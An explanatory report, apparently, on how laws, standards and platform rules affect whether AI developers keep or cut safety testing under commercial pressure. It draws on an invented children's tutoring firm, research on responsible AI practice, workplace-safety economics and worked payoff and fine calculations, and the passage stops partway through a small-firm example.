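# How external regulation and standards shape AI developers' safety decisions under commercial pressure

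## Safety work, commercial pressure and external rules

An AI developer is a firm that builds an AI model or a product on top of one, or a person who works at such a firm. Part of a developer's job is safety work, which includes the testing, safeguards, monitoring, documentation and review meant to prevent harm from a product. Commercial pressure is the push from clients, investors, rivals or launch dates to devote fewer staff and less time to this work.

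Governments, standards bodies and large technology companies also set external rules for developers, some binding and some advisory. Regulators, and staff who have to defend a testing budget, need to know whether these rules help developers refuse requests to skip tests.

### What safety work consists of

People who build AI products mean different things by safety. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), one developer talked about answers that break local laws or offend people. Another thought first of privacy and of whether the documents a system draws on support its answers. Frontier developers make the most capable general-purpose models, which some laws define by the amount of computation used in training. These developers also have to consider severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Many publish a safety framework,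 a plan for assessing and limiting those risks.

A small firm's list is more ordinary. Marlow Reading is an invented firm with twelve staff. It is building a chat tutor to help children aged eight to eleven with their reading, and it rents the underlying language model from a larger company. A chain of tutoring centres has ordered the tutor and wants it in ten weeks, for the start of term. Families will download it from an app store. Marlow's release plan looks like this:

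| Week | Product work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree the features with the client; choose a model | List what could harm a child; run the same test questions on each candidate model |
| 3–5 | Build the tutor | Build filters, a view for parents, and an alert to a trained person when a child mentions self-harm or abuse |
| 6–7 | Finish the reading exercises | Test long conversations, with testers trying to draw out harmful answers |
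| 8 | Prepare the app-store listing | Repair the failures and run every test again |
| 9 | Train the client's tutors | Review by someone who did not build the product; write up the results and known limits |
| 10 | Launch at the end of the week | Trial with 40 families, with staff reading the alerts each day |

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends that systems that talk to children have safeguards similar to those in weeks 3 to 5. It also recommends that developers limit humanlike cues and make clear what the system is and what it cannot do. The second round of tests in week 8 matters because a repair can cause a new problem. For example, a filter that blocks talk of violence may also stop a child from reporting it. If Marlow required the tutor to pass that second round before launch, this would be a release condition,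 a safety requirement that a product must meet before it ships.

Real plans can be much shorter than Marlow's, which sets aside a week for repairs and retesting alone. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore firm FoloToy, had explained how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. FoloToy pulled the bear. According to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*, it resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review".

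### Why safety work is easy to cut

Suppose the client calls in week 6 to say that a rival chain has announced its own tutor, and asks whether Marlow could launch at the end of week 8 instead. The exercises will be finished and the store listing will be up by then, so weeks 9 and 10 are mostly for the review, the write-up and the family trial. Marlow can calculate exactly what those two weeks would cost in wages, and it might also lose the contract. Their benefit is that a conversation with a distressed child does not go wrong, but nobody will ever be able to identify that conversation.

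Older industries have also faced this problem. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies of firms in fields such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. When managers demand more output, people first work longer hours, then take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, and because machines and procedures deteriorate gradually, the firm has what the paper calls a "grace period". The damage appears months later, when few people connect it with the skipped work.

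Managers can also misjudge how well pressure works. In a worked example, Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by cutting breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The manager sees all six, concludes that pressure works, and overestimates its effect by a factor of three.

Their subject was productivity, so the comparison with AI is imperfect, and it probably makes AI firms look better than they are. A factory that skips maintenance eventually has a broken machine of its own, whereas any harm from an untested AI tutor falls on a child at home, and Marlow may never hear about it.

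Cutting safety work becomes easier when earlier cuts have caused no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Earlier flights had returned safely despite damaged seals. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then the people urging delay had to prove that it was unsafe. The same reversal would happen at Marlow if people argued against a trial because the last version went out without one and nothing happened. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how safety standards slip but not how often this ends in disaster.

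*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development.

### Who is involved

Several organisations have a say in what Marlow ships:

- The model supplier is the firm whose general-purpose model others build on. Marlow, which builds its product on that model, is a downstream developer.
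- The client is an organisation that commissions or buys an AI system and can set its terms. Here it is the chain of tutoring centres.
- A platform is an app store, device maker or hosting service that decides which products reach users. Online marketplaces play the same role for toys and gadgets.
- Investors provide money and expect growth in return.
- A regulator is a public authority that applies a law and can investigate or penalise firms.
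- A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), brings companies and specialists together to agree on written specifications.

The same party can both help and hinder safety. A client that wants an early launch may also write a safety test into the contract, and an investor may fear a scandal more than a delay. Still, financial incentives at the largest AI companies mostly favor speed. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify those figures. Marlow faces similar pressure on a smaller scale, from an investor who will fund another year if the tutor has paying users by the autumn.

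Knowledge is also split between the supplier, which knows how it trained the model but does not see how Marlow's children use it, and Marlow, which has the conversations but knows little about the training.

### Kinds of external rule

An external rule is any requirement or advice that reaches a developer from outside the firm. There are four main kinds.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
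|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator to which it has given the power | Fines, orders to withdraw a product, lawsuits |
| Standard: a technical or management specification | A standards body | Nothing directly, unless a law or contract requires it; otherwise perhaps a lost certificate or sale |
| Guidance: advice on how to meet a duty or manage a risk | A regulator or another public agency | No penalty as such, though after an accident a court or regulator may ask why the firm ignored it |
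| Platform condition | An app store, marketplace, device maker or hosting service | Removal from sale or loss of access, sometimes within days |

A model supplier's terms of use work much like a platform condition, since the supplier can cut a developer off.

AI toys have recently become subject to both law and platform conditions. In November 2026 New York banned the manufacture and sale of toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years, with fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). The ban would probably not cover Marlow's tutor, which is an app, but it probably would cover the same software inside a plush owl. The law takes effect in February 2027, but some retailers have already acted. Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed one plush cat after NBC News told them that the toy had described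 firing squads and massacres to reporters. Walmart cited its rules for outside sellers. LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amazon had removed most such toys from its listings by 4 December.

Platforms can act faster than legislatures, but these shops acted after journalists had done the testing, and child-safety groups were also pressing Amazon. Private conditions can also lapse as quickly as they take effect. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. The same week, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, FoloToy said on its website that the bear was running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. Before the end of the month, Futurism found OpenAI's models among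 the bear's options again.

### A firm's own promises

Developers also set their own rules, such as ethical principles, internal release conditions and safety frameworks. These can look just like external rules, and may be stricter, but the developer can waive them. Marlow's founder can drop the family trial during the client's phone call, but couldn't if the law required one. Barkett and colleagues point out that with safety frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also defines the tests, runs them and enforces the result. A law or contract can turn a company's promise into an obligation, which gives someone outside the company a say in whether it is waived.

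Developers still have some reason to keep their promises, because breaking them in public is embarrassing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting on open AI models, describes reputational risk as often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is still unsettled. That motive is likely to be stronger in a famous company than in a small, little-known one.

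### "We are not allowed to"

The main argument for external rules is that a clear rule lets a developer refuse to do something because it is not allowed, when otherwise it could only say it would prefer not to.

In the phone call described earlier, if Marlow says only that it would prefer not to launch early, the client can bargain by offering more money or a smaller trial, or by mentioning that other firms would love the contract. If the law requires the trial, other firms would have to run one too, so the threat to go elsewhere loses much of its force. A junior engineer can also object more easily, because the objection no longer rests on that engineer's own judgement. Both effects depend on the rule binding Marlow's rivals and on the client believing that someone enforces it.

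Some evidence supports the claim. Deng and colleagues describe compliance with present and expected regulation as "a powerful lever" for getting companies to invest in this work. Staff often cite regulatory risk to persuade their managers, and the prospect of a law can prompt new roles and policies before anyone enforces it. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so it records what staff believe persuades their employers and does not measure how many tests companies kept when facing a deadline. The argument also works best in organisations with established legal and compliance departments, which Marlow does not have.

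*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) makes a more abstract argument using a mathematical model. A regulator sets minimum safety levels, one firm creates a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Suitable minimums on both firms work as a commitment device, holding them to a level of safety investment that can leave each better off and make the product safer. The mathematical model includes no client or launch date, so it supports the general idea of binding oneself but doesn't test the situation in Marlow's phone call.

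### Too vague, too weak, or only on paper

A rule may be too vague to settle a disagreement. If the law requires Marlow to take "appropriate measures" to protect children, Marlow may think that includes a trial with 40 families, while the client's lawyer may think the filters are enough. The two sides are then arguing from preference again. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often regard AI regulation as too abstract or too hard to put into practice, and recommend tying requirements to particular stages of development.

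A clear rule may still be too weak. If the fine is smaller than the value of the contract, or nobody checks compliance, an experienced client won't accept "not allowed" as a reason to refuse. A weak rule can also make products less safe than having no rule. In a model by Laufer and colleagues, this can happen when a low minimum safety standard applies only to the downstream firm. The supplier knows that the downstream firm must reach the minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety itself. In one numerical example with three downstream firms, two products ended up less safe. This result is theoretical, but it gives Marlow a reason to care what the law requires of its supplier.

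The last doubt is about symbolic compliance, where a firm adopts the policies and paperwork a rule requires without changing its decisions or risks. Marlow, for example, could hold its week 9 review in an afternoon, file the form and launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can leave ethical oversight with little influence while the committees and policies stay in place. The study relies on company documents, public statements and reports, which only partly show how particular decisions were made. Barkett and colleagues go further, arguing that a firm can complete every safety process in good faith and still drift towards disaster.

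Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. A detailed checklist gives Marlow something definite to read out to the client, but it also lets a less careful firm treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes. A broad duty to keep children safe is harder to satisfy by filling in a form, but it gives Marlow little to cite on the phone with the client in week 6.

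## Finding out which safety work is cut, and who presses for it

When Marlow's client asks for an earlier launch, everyone on the call knows which tests could be cut. Most cuts are harder to see because nobody describes them as cuts. A developer can find them by comparing the release plan with what staff did.

Suppose Marlow makes this comparison at the end of week 8 and finds three differences:

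- Testers spent three days on long conversations, although the plan gave them two weeks.
- When a child mentions self-harm or abuse, the alert reaches a trained person in a daily summary instead of straight away.
- After the repairs, staff repeated only the tests that the tutor had failed. The plan was to repeat all of them.

Marlow needs to know the cause of each one before choosing a remedy. A law that persuades a client to wait will not help much if the problem is a shortage of testers.

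### Short time and too few people

The broadest evidence on causes comes from Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 in which researchers studied people who work on AI in industry. They left out papers that only presented a tool and papers about developers who all worked in universities or government.

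Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 interviewees per study. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, often alongside interviews. They observed people in their workplace in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two, so nearly all the evidence is what people report about their own work.

Lack of time is a frequent complaint. Testers often have to work within timetables and budgets that product teams have already set. In two recent studies, participants said they had managed only surface-level bias checks and could have done deeper ones with more time. Such a check still appears in the records as complete. Marlow would learn more from the number of test conversations and the hours spent on them than from a tick beside "long conversations".

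Many of the studies also describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Companies assign engineers to the core model first, and managers tend to use new posts for product development. Staff on the responsible AI teams take on work outside their formal roles, which researchers link to burnout. Some of their colleagues choose projects with better resources. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated posts than before, but they still find a large gap between these teams and the rest of AI development.

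Deng and colleagues also found that leaders often push back when this work would cost money or delay a launch. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of people who promote ethics inside technology companies, one participant described being "very loud" about slowing down as "a risky thing to do". Others said that people too junior to be making the decision often had to give teams the bad news. Several hesitated to let the researchers record or quote them, especially if they still worked in the industry, so interviews may miss some of the worst cases. A manager who asks staff in a meeting who is pressing them to cut safety work will have the same difficulty, so it helps to let them answer anonymously.

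A test may be missing because staff don't know how to run it, not because someone pressed to cut it. In more than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people whose job included responsible AI often lacked the training to do it well. Some had applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing which ones suited their product. If Marlow's testers don't know how to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot, giving them two more weeks will achieve little. It is worth asking them whether they could run the test properly if they had the time.

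### Small firms and the people they have to please

Startups have more trouble than large companies finding support for safety work. In one reviewed study, people in small businesses understood why they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. Large companies at least have staff whose main job is to run such checks.

Founders may also care more about careful testing than the people who fund them or buy from them. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI startups. Many valued scientific rigour, but influential outsiders either lacked the technical knowledge to appreciate it or were more interested in business priorities. The entrepreneurs responded by exaggerating in their marketing while trying to keep to their own standards inside the firm. Such claims can cause trouble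 later. If Marlow has already told an investor that its tutor is safe for every child, asking for two more weeks to test that claim will be awkward.

Developers of virtual-reality (VR) apps describe similar pressures. In *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users*, S.B., Sabir and Das (2024) interviewed 18 people who had experienced harassment in VR and asked what would make them safer. The users suggested live moderators, separate spaces for children and adults, and a record of a person's bad behaviour that would carry over from one app to another. The researchers then presented these ideas to nine developers.

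Most of the nine developers thought that VR companies did not treat safety as a priority. One said that development effort goes into appealing to investors and clients, so moderation tends to come after something has gone wrong. Two said that small teams had no capacity for safety features. One of them worked in a team of three, which could not supply a moderator for every virtual room. A third recalled that when developing an app, "the last thing I was going to add was safety features". Another said that a company can replace the women who leave because of harassment by recruiting more teenage boys, and its figures will still go up.

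Two of the developers wanted external rules. One wished for clear regulations and knew of no checklist of safety features, but was unsure whether one already existed. Another suggested that app stores could reject apps without certain protections, which "would force all the devs to have at least something". Others doubted that the industry could agree on a common standard, because the big companies rarely cooperate and enforcement would be hard.

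Nine interviews can show that these pressures exist and how some developers think about them, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, one developer out of nine could reflect a true share anywhere from under 1% to nearly half. The nine volunteered through LinkedIn groups and Reddit, so the sample was not random. All lived in the United States, and they included two researchers and a hobbyist. The interviewers asked directly about industry standards, which may have prompted some of the interest in them. Meta, which runs a VR app store, supported the research with a gift. A developer who wishes for a regulation might still resent or ignore it when a launch is due.

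### What persuades managers to pay for safety work

Deng and colleagues identified four ways in which staff might win more support from their teams and leaders.

The first is to make the work easier. Many developers want tools that fit into their existing routines and help them decide what to do with a result. If Marlow writes a script that asks every new version of the tutor the same test questions, repeating the tests takes minutes, and a manager has less reason to skip them.

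Many staff have also argued to senior managers that responsible AI protects profit and reputation in the long run, but several studies warn that this argument can turn the work into branding. A company that tests only because testing is profitable may stop if that changes.

Demand from customers is more immediate. In two of the studies, work on explaining a system's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Marlow could try this by suggesting that the tutoring chain ask for the test results in the contract. The chain's software buyer may be thinking about the start of term, but its child-protection officer would probably want to read the results.

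The fourth motivator is regulation, for which the review has some evidence beyond staff accounts of persuading their managers. In four surveys, developers ranked privacy as their top concern. Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Developers in Europe were also consistently more aware of responsible AI than those in the United States and Britain, and often cited EU rules as a reason. Culture may explain some of the difference, and one study pointed to Germany's tradition of works councils.

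Awareness does not guarantee that anyone does the work. A few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, found that companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise. If a law requires Marlow to plan a trial with 40 families, Marlow still has to find someone to run it.

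These findings may not hold everywhere. Most participants came from Western countries, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the research also concerned older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to generative AI. They call in particular for research inside frontier developers, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but also have an interest in how it is perceived.

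### What public records show about large companies

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on five points: what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures could affect a decision, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could get a concern reviewed or a launch delayed, and what the outcome was.

Google had spread responsibility for ethical oversight across engineering, legal, policy, product and research teams, which made disagreements harder to settle. It also drew public criticism for dismissing two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Prominent safety researchers left OpenAI while it was expanding its commercial products. Meta often dealt with problems after a release instead of during development. Microsoft had well-established review procedures and less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, but Frimpong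 concludes that rapid commercial growth could weaken its oversight too.

Microsoft's case shows how little public documents reveal about particular decisions. The lack of visible conflict might mean that its reviews work well or that its staff keep their disagreements private.

Frimpong selected firms that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes, so the study cannot compare them with firms that had less competition and conflict. A single researcher interpreted the documents, without interviews or internal records. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how oversight loses influence, but it cannot establish that competition was the cause.

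Its headings are still useful to people who can see internal records. A reviewer inside a company, or a regulator with the power to request documents, could ask who can delay a release and when that person last did so. If that person never has, the reviewer or regulator should look at what happened to past objections.

### How financial pressure affects safety in other industries

Nobody has yet measured how much testing AI developers cut when money is short. Economists have studied a similar problem in older industries, using the injury records that US employers have to keep.

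Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied pressure from the stock market, where a company's share price can drop sharply if its earnings per share fall even slightly short of analysts' forecasts. They assumed that companies that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, were the most likely to have strained to do so, and compared injuries at these companies with injuries at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Their data covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces.

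*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) reports that about 1 in 24 employees had a reported injury at companies that only just met earnings expectations, compared with 1 in 27 at other companies. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the difference in injury rates as roughly 12%. At the companies under pressure, injuries rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. They also rose with output per worker, which suggests that people were working faster or longer.

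The researchers used earnings to infer the pressure and did not observe managers cutting safety budgets. Some companies will have landed just above the forecast by luck, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and in companies that relied heavily on government contracts (public bodies may turn away bidders with poor safety records). In each case, someone outside management makes injuries harder to ignore. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that an external rule works better when it has consequences that managers notice at the time.

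Debt seems to have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of the value of its assets, its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher relative to the average. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. The paper notes that the 5.6% increase is larger than existing estimates of how much an inspection with a penalty, or a union, changes injury rates. This suggests that a firm's finances can affect safety more than a regulator's visit does, although a change in debt of that size is substantial.

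A badly run firm might have both high debts and many injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for events that changed a firm's cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three, and compared injuries at the workplaces affected with injuries at similar workplaces that were not:

| Event | Effect on cash | Injuries, for a typical-sized change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| A US tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | More cash for firms with foreign profits | 8.7% lower |
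| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Less cash for firms with large debts falling due | 11.9% higher |
| Rising oil prices in the 2000s | More cash for the non-oil businesses of oil companies | 8.4% lower |

The tax break provides the most convincing comparison. The two groups of workplaces compared in the credit crisis already differed before it began, and the oil figures come from workplaces belonging to only 19 companies. Still, all three results point the same way, and it is hard to think of a single flaw that would produce them all.

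Lenders and competitors can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links injuries to the cost-cutting that creditors demand after a firm breaks the terms of a loan. In *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, McManus and Schaur found that growing imports from China between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates in competing US industries, particularly at smaller workplaces. They attribute this to firms putting productivity ahead of safety when they are at risk of closing. Startups describe their own position in similar terms.

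More money does not always make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied US metal mines over three decades. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. The mine was earning more, but each hour spent on training or repairs also cost it more in lost output. When the price rose for a different metal, produced by another mine with the same owner, injuries fell. The mine could then share in the owner's extra cash without having a new reason to rush.

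Marlow might skip a test because it cannot pay a tester, while a frontier developer with billions to spend might skip the same test because a rival is about to release a model. Funding would help Marlow run the test, but it might only help the frontier developer move faster.

Investors can also protect safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts, especially where internal controls are weak. UCLA Anderson Review describes research finding that safety records improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. The new owners planned to sell the companies again, and a buyer would examine those records. Marlow's investor might take more interest in the family trial if a future buyer were likely to ask for the results.

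These effects will not be the same size in AI. An employer pays for some injuries through insurance, lost working time and higher wages. Financial pressure could therefore do more damage at a firm like Marlow, whose product would harm people outside the firm.

### Tracing a cut to its source

Marlow can now return to the three differences it found in week 8. The table lists signs of pressure from a client, an investor or the schedule. Each is worth checking, but none is proof by itself.

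| Source of pressure | Signs in the plan and the records | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Changes follow a call or a demonstration. Safeguards that create work for the client get smaller. The contract sets a delivery date but mentions no tests. | Would the client accept the original plan if every supplier had to follow it? |
| Investor | Staff move from testing to demonstrations or features that attract users. Cuts come shortly before a funding round or a financial report. Marketing promises more than the tests have shown. | Would the work come back if the firm had money for another year? |
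| Schedule | Safety work comes last and absorbs every earlier delay. Tests get shorter, but the records still show them as complete. The people who build the product are also the only testers. | Would the work come back if the launch moved by two weeks? |

The long-conversation tests were short because the two engineers responsible for them were also responsible for the reading exercises, which took longer than expected. This was a schedule problem, made worse by thin staffing. The alert changed after the client's tutors complained at a demonstration about interruptions, so the pressure came from the client. The second round of tests was incomplete because Marlow's founder had asked an engineer to prepare a demonstration for the investor.

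The investor never asked Marlow to drop a test, and may not know the tests exist. Managers often act on what they think an investor or client wants, so Marlow should ask before assuming they would refuse. The tutoring chain, for example, might agree to immediate alerts if they went to one trained staff member instead of every tutor.

This kind of tracing requires a short record of each change to a developer's safety work: the date, the original plan, the new plan, the reason, who asked for the change and who agreed to it. Staff should write the record when the change happens, because by launch day people will remember a decision to send alerts once a day as a design choice and may have forgotten the tutors' complaint.

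The record should also include who chose the deadline. The client chose Marlow's launch date to match the start of term, though Marlow's staff may think of it as fixed. If the tests need another week, Marlow will have to raise it with the client, and hiring another tester in week 9 may be too late to help.

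## Estimating whether a rule changes the commercial calculation

Suppose Marlow asks the tutoring chain for another week, and the chain replies that a rival, Fernhill Learning, can deliver on time because it does not run family trials. Whether a law requiring trials would help depends on how it would change both firms' profits, and simple arithmetic gives a rough answer.

### Why two firms may both cut testing

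Suppose Marlow and Fernhill must each decide whether to keep or cut their testing. The table shows each firm's profit in invented units.

| | Fernhill keeps testing | Fernhill cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Marlow keeps testing** | Marlow 10, Fernhill 10 | Marlow 4, Fernhill 12 |
| **Marlow cuts testing** | Marlow 12, Fernhill 4 | Marlow 6, Fernhill 6 |

If only one firm cuts safety work, it launches first and takes clients from the other. If both do, neither gets a head start, and both lose sales when parents hear about harmful answers.

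If Fernhill keeps testing, Marlow earns 12 by cutting testing and 10 by keeping it. If Fernhill cuts testing, Marlow earns 6 by cutting and 4 by keeping. Cutting earns Marlow 2 more in either case. Fernhill faces the same payoffs, so both firms cut and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept testing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a law penalises firms that skip tests. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 30 with a one-in-ten chance counts as 3. A firm that skips tests while its rival tests then earns 9, less than the 10 it would earn by testing. If the rival skips tests, skipping them too earns 3, less than the 4 from testing. Both firms therefore keep testing, earn 10 each and pay no fines. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect. With an expected penalty of 1, both firms still skip tests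 and earn 5 each.

The penalty has to apply to both firms. If Fernhill is based abroad and the law doesn't cover it, Marlow keeps testing and earns 4, while Fernhill cuts testing and earns 12. Marlow would have earned 6 with no law, so it should check which other firms a rule covers before welcoming it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this reasoning to AI companies. The three worked at OpenAI at the time. They list five things that make a firm more likely to keep up its safety work when it expects to gain from others doing the same:

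- It is more confident that its rival will keep testing.
- It earns more when both firms test.
- It loses less if it tests alone.
- It gains less if it cuts alone.
- It loses more if both firms cut.

A fine works through the last two. In the Marlow example, confidence that Fernhill will test makes no difference by itself, because cutting earns Marlow 2 more whatever Fernhill does. Confidence would matter if clients could see who had tested. Suppose a firm that cuts alone then earns 9 instead of 12. Marlow would earn more by testing if Fernhill tests (10 against 9), but more by cutting if Fernhill cuts (6 against 4). On average, testing would earn Marlow more if the chance that Fernhill will test is above two in three. A law that made both firms publish their test results might therefore work without a large fine, provided that clients read the results and each firm is confident enough that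 the other will test.

### What the market may already reward

Firms in many industries gain from launching early, yet most, including drug companies, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that firms in established industries have to bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties.

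Askell and colleagues expect the same incentives to be weaker for AI companies. A client cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, and even the developer may not know how it will behave. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as the children who use Marlow's tutor.

There are reasons to be less pessimistic. Being first is not always an advantage, since a later firm can learn from the leader's mistakes and may know more about what regulators want. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios. Firms also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. If Marlow and Fernhill expect to compete for contracts for ten years, cutting tests this term may cost them more than the table shows.

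Experiments with people give some support to both sides of this argument. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which two players, acting as companies, choose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice always brings a larger gain within the round, but it adds to the company's risk of a later loss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game have no clients or colleagues, so the result is weak evidence of how often real firms cut tests. It does suggest that a regulator should watch the firms that are behind, which may have more to gain from a shortcut.

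A shared danger can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

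When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leading firm will pause to let safety research catch up, even without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if firms can temporarily hide their most advanced models, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

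This kind of restraint seems more likely for severe risks than for ordinary ones. A harmful answer from Marlow's tutor would not put Fernhill out of business. Even with severe risks, firms will hold back only if they believe that the danger is high and that rivals will slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the prospectus for the company's public share offering and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. Anthropic would rather not be the firm that earns 4 in the earlier table.

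### When cutting tests pays for one firm

A regulator deciding how large a fine should be needs actual sums of money. For a single firm that cares only about profit, cutting safety work pays when:

**gain from cutting > (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other expected losses**

This example uses Anthropic's revenue, but doesn't imply that Anthropic has made such a calculation. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would account for 2% of revenue, and finishing its tests would delay its release by two weeks. The delay would cost about $3.7 million a day, or $52 million in total.

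This comparison of two possible fines leaves out other losses for now. AI laws include both fixed fines and fines set as a percentage of turnover.

A fixed fine of $1 million would not change the decision. Even if the regulator caught the firm every time, cutting would still leave it $51 million better off.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion for a firm with an assumed turnover of $50 billion. (Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so another quarter like the third would bring its total for the year to about $50 billion.) The $52 million gained by cutting the tests is 3.5% of that fine, so cutting them no longer pays if the firm thinks it has more than about a 1-in-29 chance of paying the full fine.

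The answer changes with the length of the delay and the value of the product:

| Delay avoided | Share of revenue from the new model | Gain from cutting | Chance of a $1.5 billion fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2% | $52 million | 3.5% |
| Two weeks | 10% | $259 million | 17% |
| Three months | 2% | $340 million | 23% |
| Three months | 10% | $1.7 billion | Not possible; the gain exceeds the fine |

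The same fine can therefore be large enough to deter a developer from skipping a short test on a minor product but too small to deter it from skipping a long test on a major one. The US metal mines whose safety violations rose with the price of their metal fit this pattern, since the reward for rushing grew while the penalties stayed the same.

These figures overstate the gain from cutting because they treat all delayed revenue as lost profit. A new model costs money to run, and some customers would still buy it two weeks later. A customer who chooses a rival in those two weeks, though, may stay with it for years. A firm's finance staff could replace the 2% with a better estimate, but an outside regulator would probably have to work with a range.

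The chance of a penalty is even harder to estimate. The regulator has to discover that the firm skipped a test, prove that the law required it, and decide to impose the full fine. If each step has a one-in-three chance, the overall chance is about 3.7%, which is barely enough to deter the smallest cut in the table. Deterrence also depends on the chance managers perceive, which may fall each time they cut a test and hear nothing from the regulator.

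### The same fines for a small firm

For Marlow, the effects of the two fines are reversed. Suppose it has an annual turnover of $1 million. Refusing the early launch would give it a 30% chance of losing a $300,000 contract, an expected loss of $90,000. The extra two weeks would also use $30,000 of staff time, so the expected gain from cutting them is $120,000.

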